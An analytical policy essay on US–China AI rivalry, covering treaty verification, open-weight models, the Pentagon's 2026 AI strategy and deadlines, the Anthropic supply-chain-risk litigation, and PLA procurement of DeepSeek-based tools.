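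Belfield's main incentive, access to chips, also works less well on China than on most countries, because the US government already withholds the best American chips and the Chinese government wants independence from American suppliers. A Chinese laboratory that trained on Huawei's chips would lose little by staying outside the system, unless the Chinese government registered those chips.

Embedded evaluators watch the training process itself, so they can learn far more than a chip registry shows. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But evaluators invited by an American company may not convince the Chinese government, and neither government is likely to let the other's experts work in its leading laboratories.

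Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects the two leaders to negotiate directly after an AI accident that kills many people, but warns that the technology to check China's compliance doesn't yet exist. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on that technology now, although they aren't sure that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks. Speeding up this work seems sensible, because leaders negotiating during a crisis could not wait years for the tools.

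### Open-weight models and third countries

Even perfect verification in two countries would not affect models that anyone can already download. According to the Trivium podcast, about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones.

How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If the aim is to delay more capable models, an agreement between the US and China could work for a while, since going beyond existing open-weight models still takes a lot of compute. Mistral, the closest developer elsewhere, was about 16 months behind in August. It would need about that long to catch up if the American and Chinese frontier stood still and it kept up its pace, or longer if the US stopped selling it chips.

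A two-country agreement meant to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals would fail unless it also restricted the publication of model weights. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. An ability that American companies sell under close supervision in January could therefore be available as a free, unsupervised download by the summer.

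Restricting publication would hurt Chinese firms more than American ones, which already keep most of their best models closed. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to chips. Its attitude could also change without a deal. The Trivium podcast suggests that a major security incident might lead China to control open-weight releases more tightly.

Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that other countries could lose influence over the rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race. But some of these countries have leverage, because a registry of advanced chips would need cooperation from TSMC in Taiwan and the South Korean memory makers, and a limit on new chip factories would need cooperation from ASML in the Netherlands. Other countries could also supply inspectors whom neither the US nor China controls. Belfield suggests that an international agency could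 develop from the existing network of AI safety institutes, whose members include Britain, Japan, Singapore and Canada.

Countries without frontier developers would want something in return for their cooperation. Belfield's proposed agency would monitor compliance, promote research and share access to AI. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange, but it let five states keep their weapons while the others promised not to build any. Middle powers would probably be more willing to accept limits on their own chips if the inspections also covered the American and Chinese laboratories.

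## The pace of military adoption

A lead in frontier models adds to a country's military power only if its armed forces can get the models and use them. A headline about an army "adopting AI" could mean that it has a frontier model, buys access to one, or uses one in operations. Anthropic and OpenAI have frontier models, and the Pentagon buys access from companies like these. It has used that access mostly for office work so far, so the purchases are weak evidence of how it fights.

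### How rivalry could lead to less testing

Critics of an arms race in AI worry that rivalry will make armed forces adopt the technology faster and test it less. The argument goes like this:

1. Each side expects the other to field military AI soon.
2. Its leaders decide that being late is more dangerous than using a system that sometimes fails.
3. They set deadlines and reward speed.
4. Testing takes time, so officials with a deadline to meet shorten or skip it.
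5. The other side notices the faster fielding and reacts in the same way.

American policy already contains the first three steps. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) describes military AI as a race, orders officials to measure how fast they deploy it, and tells them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

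It is harder to tell whether American forces will test less. The strategy orders officials to eliminate "blockers" to "test and evaluation and certification", among other things, which could mean getting the tests done faster or doing without them. It also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements unless they come from legislation. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney discusses the strategy's deadlines alongside binding provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which the board could not waive.

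There are some signs of the feedback in step 5. CSET argues that China's quick prototyping and purchasing should motivate American leaders to reform their own. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that the Pentagon was moving at "wartime speed" to field capabilities faster than adversaries could adapt. But people can cite a rival to justify what they already wanted to do, so such statements are weak evidence that rivalry caused the decisions.

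### The American strategy and its deadlines

Hegseth's strategy sets up seven projects. Three are for combat, and one of these would use AI agents in everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Two are for intelligence and two for administration. The strategy also sets unusually short deadlines:

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 7 days | Justify any refusal to give the department's AI office data it requests |
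| 30 days | Name a senior person in each service and command to bring AI into its work |
| 30 days after a model's public release | Have the newest models in use |
| 90 days | Set tests of models' "objectivity" for use in purchasing |
| 180 days | Put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services |
| Six months | Demonstrate early versions of the seven projects to users |

The best-documented project is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than a million users after two months. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million by July, about 57% of the department's three million staff.

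These numbers count the people who have tried the portal but don't measure what it did for them. Some staff have little choice about using AI, as one official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that subordinates must run every piece of work through it at least once before bringing it in. Under the strategy, future funding depends mainly on measured usage and effects on missions. Usage is far easier to measure, so managers may reward it whether or not the work improves.

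OpenAI's arrival on the portal gives a rough idea of the Department of War's pace. The department announced on 9 February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT. In June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported a new date of early July. The department launched the product on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes some of that time to months of security testing, so the pressure for speed had not eliminated testing, at least for unclassified work.

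This isn't a direct test of the 30-day rule, which concerns the time from a model's public release to its use. Adding a new supplier may also take much longer than updating a model from an approved one. But the delay was about as long as the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones, and the two kinds of delay add up:

months behind the frontier in service = lag of the best available model + time from its release to its use

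Slow fielding could use up almost all of the American lead. If American forces could get the best model but took seven months to put it into service, they would be using seven-month-old capabilities. If China's armed forces took one month to field a model that was seven months behind the frontier at release, their capabilities would be eight months old. These fielding times are hypothetical. The 30-day rule, if the department could meet it, would preserve most of the lead.

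The Pentagon's headline budget for autonomy and AI is a misleading measure of how fast it is adopting AI. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that the Defense Department requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal year 2026, the first time it had given them their own budget line. The money covers drones, unmanned ships and ground vehicles, and the software to support them. Only $200 million, or 1.5%, was for "AI and automation" specifically. Anthropic spent nearly 50 times that amount on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. With a budget that small, the Pentagon has to buy frontier models from companies that earn most of their money from other customers.

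### The dispute with Anthropic

Buying from such companies means negotiating with them, and in 2026 one negotiation failed. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

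Anthropic says that the department insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, and that the company then agreed to drop every other restriction. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises this account from a court filing. Hegseth's strategy later made the demand a rule for all suppliers.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth announced that they were cutting Anthropic off. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the measures also required all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company,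 even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. The courts reached different outcomes, but their reasoning did not conflict. One law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The California court ruled in August that this did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith, and called the government's record "slim". The other law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to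 doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

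### Who needed whom

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic some bargaining power in the dispute, because the department could not replace the model overnight. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Vincent that relying on only one model had been a mistake regardless of the quarrel, since the supplier might have fallen behind the frontier. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. If the 180 days began with Hegseth's declaration, the deadline had already passed on 30 August. Still, the department had replaced most of a deeply embedded product in about six months, so Anthropic's advantage was temporary.

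Other American developers were available to take over. ChatGPT and Grok now run on Maven Smart System, Palantir's software that combines military data. Michael says Maven's users prefer the new ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own decision, though, and another official told Vincent about paying for Claude privately.

The Pentagon's earlier dependence therefore had less to do with how few firms can build frontier models than with how few had models on its classified networks. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer in the country, the department would have had to accept its terms, force it to comply, or use a worse model. With several developers, one company's refusal doesn't stop the others from supplying the department.

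Anthropic could afford to refuse because its contract was worth about 2% of what it spent in 2025. A firm that depended on defence work would have had to give in. The ban on contractors was a more serious threat, because many large companies do some work for the Pentagon. But the appeals ruling leaves the rest of the government free to use Claude. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that in October Anthropic expanded an agreement to sell to federal, state and local agencies at a discount. Anthropic says weekly users of its government product have increased about eightfold since February.

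The Pentagon also may not have removed the limits it objected to. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI published this on 8 July, the deadline for "any lawful use" clauses. A contract could contain both these limits and such a clause without conflict if the department accepts that the forbidden uses are unlawful, or does not want to pursue them. Much then depends on who decides whether a particular use is forbidden. The appeals court gave weight to the concern that Anthropic would block tasks the department considered permitted under the contract, and the same disagreement could arise with any supplier.

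### What the public knows about operations

There is good evidence that Claude has been used in military operations, but little detail about how. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April appeals court order, which says that the Department of War began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024. That phrase could cover anything from summarising reports to suggesting targets. Anthropic's filing gives the start date as March 2025, perhaps because it counts only use under a policy written for government customers.

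The public evidence for Iran is weaker still, and press reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's role in American operations there, as Ferguson warns. In refusing to suspend the designation, the judges said they would not lightly interfere with how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This shows that the court considered AI important to a country at war, but not what Claude did in Iran or whether the result would have been different without it.

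### Military-civil fusion and the PLA's suppliers

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) also draws on civilian technology. Under Deng Xiaoping, the state encouraged defence companies to make civilian products. Military-civil fusion is meant to bring civilian technology into the armed forces and open defence contracts to civilian firms. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. The government now uses the term less often in public but has kept the goals.

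In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) tested how far that fusion has gone. They collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and sorted the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts into state-owned companies, research institutions, and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

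The traditional suppliers, state-owned companies and research institutions with defence ties, still lead, making up 11 of the 15 biggest winners. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations were nontraditional vendors, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these vendors were less than 15 years old. Some may have hidden ties to the state, since the study relied on what companies say about themselves. McFaul and colleagues also can't tell whether military-civil fusion caused the nontraditional vendors' success.

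The contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, and covered robots, virtual reality and logistics systems as well as language models. That average is too little to develop a frontier model. The PLA's public contracts were for applications, but its secret contracts may look quite different.

The number of awards grew from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16% increase, but their own counts give 20%. The value of the awards grew by 12.5%. These data show steady growth, with no sign of a sudden rush.

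### Open-weight models in the PLA

DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, just after the period these notices cover. Within about a month, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle "powered by DeepSeek" that could carry out combat support by itself, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Equipping an army with such a vehicle is harder than unveiling one, but published weights let a manufacturer start work at once.

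Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private companies led in winning PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based tools and that some pilot projects were already under way. CSET researchers have also seen requests for Alibaba's models and those of the speech-technology firm iFlytek, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

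Tenders and contract awards show what military units wanted and bought, but not whether soldiers use the systems or whether the systems work. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) read thousands of the PLA's requests and treat them as evidence of its priorities and ambitions. A request for a system can even mean that the PLA lacks it.

Open weights also give a military more bargaining power over its suppliers. DeepSeek could not restrict the PLA's use of its model as Anthropic restricted the Pentagon's, even if it wanted to, because contractors can run the model on a military network without DeepSeek's permission. The PLA can also choose among many firms that adapt the same model. However, the model is some months behind the frontier, and the developer has not promised to keep improving it.

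The Emerging Technology Observatory notes that many of these models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips, and sees this as a reason to restrict the chips. Restrictions may well make the PLA's future models weaker. But weights already published will remain available, and most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the study by McFaul and colleagues are not under American sanctions. If the controls lengthen China's lag by three or four months, they could also affect its army less than an ordinary procurement delay would.

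### What holds adoption back

Access to a frontier model does not seem to be the main obstacle in everyday military work. The official who pays for Claude told Vincent that they get as much done in 20 minutes with it at home as in four hours on government systems, though this is one person's impression. The official blamed the lack of connections between GenAI.mil and other software. The portal could not read the official's inbox, and its users could not build agents.

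AI tools can produce much better results when their developers work directly with users. A Pentagon task force sent a team to work in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, and the agent they built cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to the team's leader in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. He considers it essential to go where the users are and learn their mission, but that is hard to do for the Defense Department's three million people.

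Data is another obstacle. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that in July the department gave Accenture an $821 million order for work on its War Data Platform, including data operations, security and connections between tools. The order is worth four times Anthropic's old contract. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a model can infer sensitive information from records that are harmless separately. Maintenance schedules, spare parts and deployment plans, for example, might together reveal which units will be unready in two months. To prevent this, an army has to limit the data a model can access, which makes the model less useful.

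According to Recorded Future (2025), the PLA is probably concerned that foreign intelligence services could use AI to fill the internet with convincing fakes and mislead its analysts. A better language model would not remove the problem, since its input would still include the fakes.

Doctrine, the set of principles by which an army fights, also changes slowly. Hegseth's strategy tries to speed up the change by threatening the funding of exercises that make no serious use of AI. It tells the services to redesign their routines around AI instead of adding AI to existing ones. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael has said the department has historically deployed too little AI. The United States had the best models for several of those years.

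In hacking, by contrast, a few months' lead in models may be worth more than good data or well-trained staff. Chinese models could not match the best American ones at finding ways into software, and an attacker with a better model may need little help from the rest of the organisation. The same could become true of planning by autonomous agents.

### Rivalry, war and better models

Military use of AI has grown as talk of a race has become more common, but some of that growth came before Hegseth's strategy. Claude was in use by 2024, GenAI.mil opened a month before the strategy, and the PLA's awards were already rising. Other things changed too. In 2026 the United States was at war, which is a reason to want any useful tool quickly, whatever China does, and Congress had provided extra money that the strategy draws on.

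Better models are probably the most important cause of the recent surge. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could use for free, and the PLA's interest in DeepSeek grew over the following months. The rivalry between the United States and China did not change much that January. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports CSET's view that China experiments with whatever is available and counts on small gains adding up. An army with this approach would adopt more AI whenever civilian AI improved, even without a rival.

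The race framing has a clearer effect on the Pentagon's rules for AI than on its decision to buy it. War and better models would give the Pentagon reasons to buy AI anyway, but they would not by themselves lead it to accept "imperfect alignment" or rank its projects by speed. Hegseth justified those choices by citing a race. So far there is little public evidence on whether they have led to more failures, and armed forces have reasons to keep failures secret.

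### International commitments

The United States and China have no binding agreement with each other to limit military AI. Their most specific joint commitment dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This constrains them little, since neither government seems to want AI to launch its missiles, and neither can check the other's command system.

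US and Chinese support for broader principles on military AI has weakened. In The Hague in 2023, both countries backed a call for responsible use of AI by armed forces. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not.

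The United States launched its own voluntary declaration in 2023. More than 50 states endorsed it, but China did not. It calls for governments to test military AI rigorously and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Hegseth's strategy does not mention the declaration, and the strategy's instruction to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed is hard to reconcile with it.

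New promises about testing or human approval would be hard to verify, because an outsider who sees a strike can't tell whether an officer or a program chose the target. To convince each other, the US and Chinese militaries would have to reveal how their systems work. At a conference on military AI in November, OpenAI's Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official, said that anyone sharing information with China in AI talks should first consider how much they can expect to get back.
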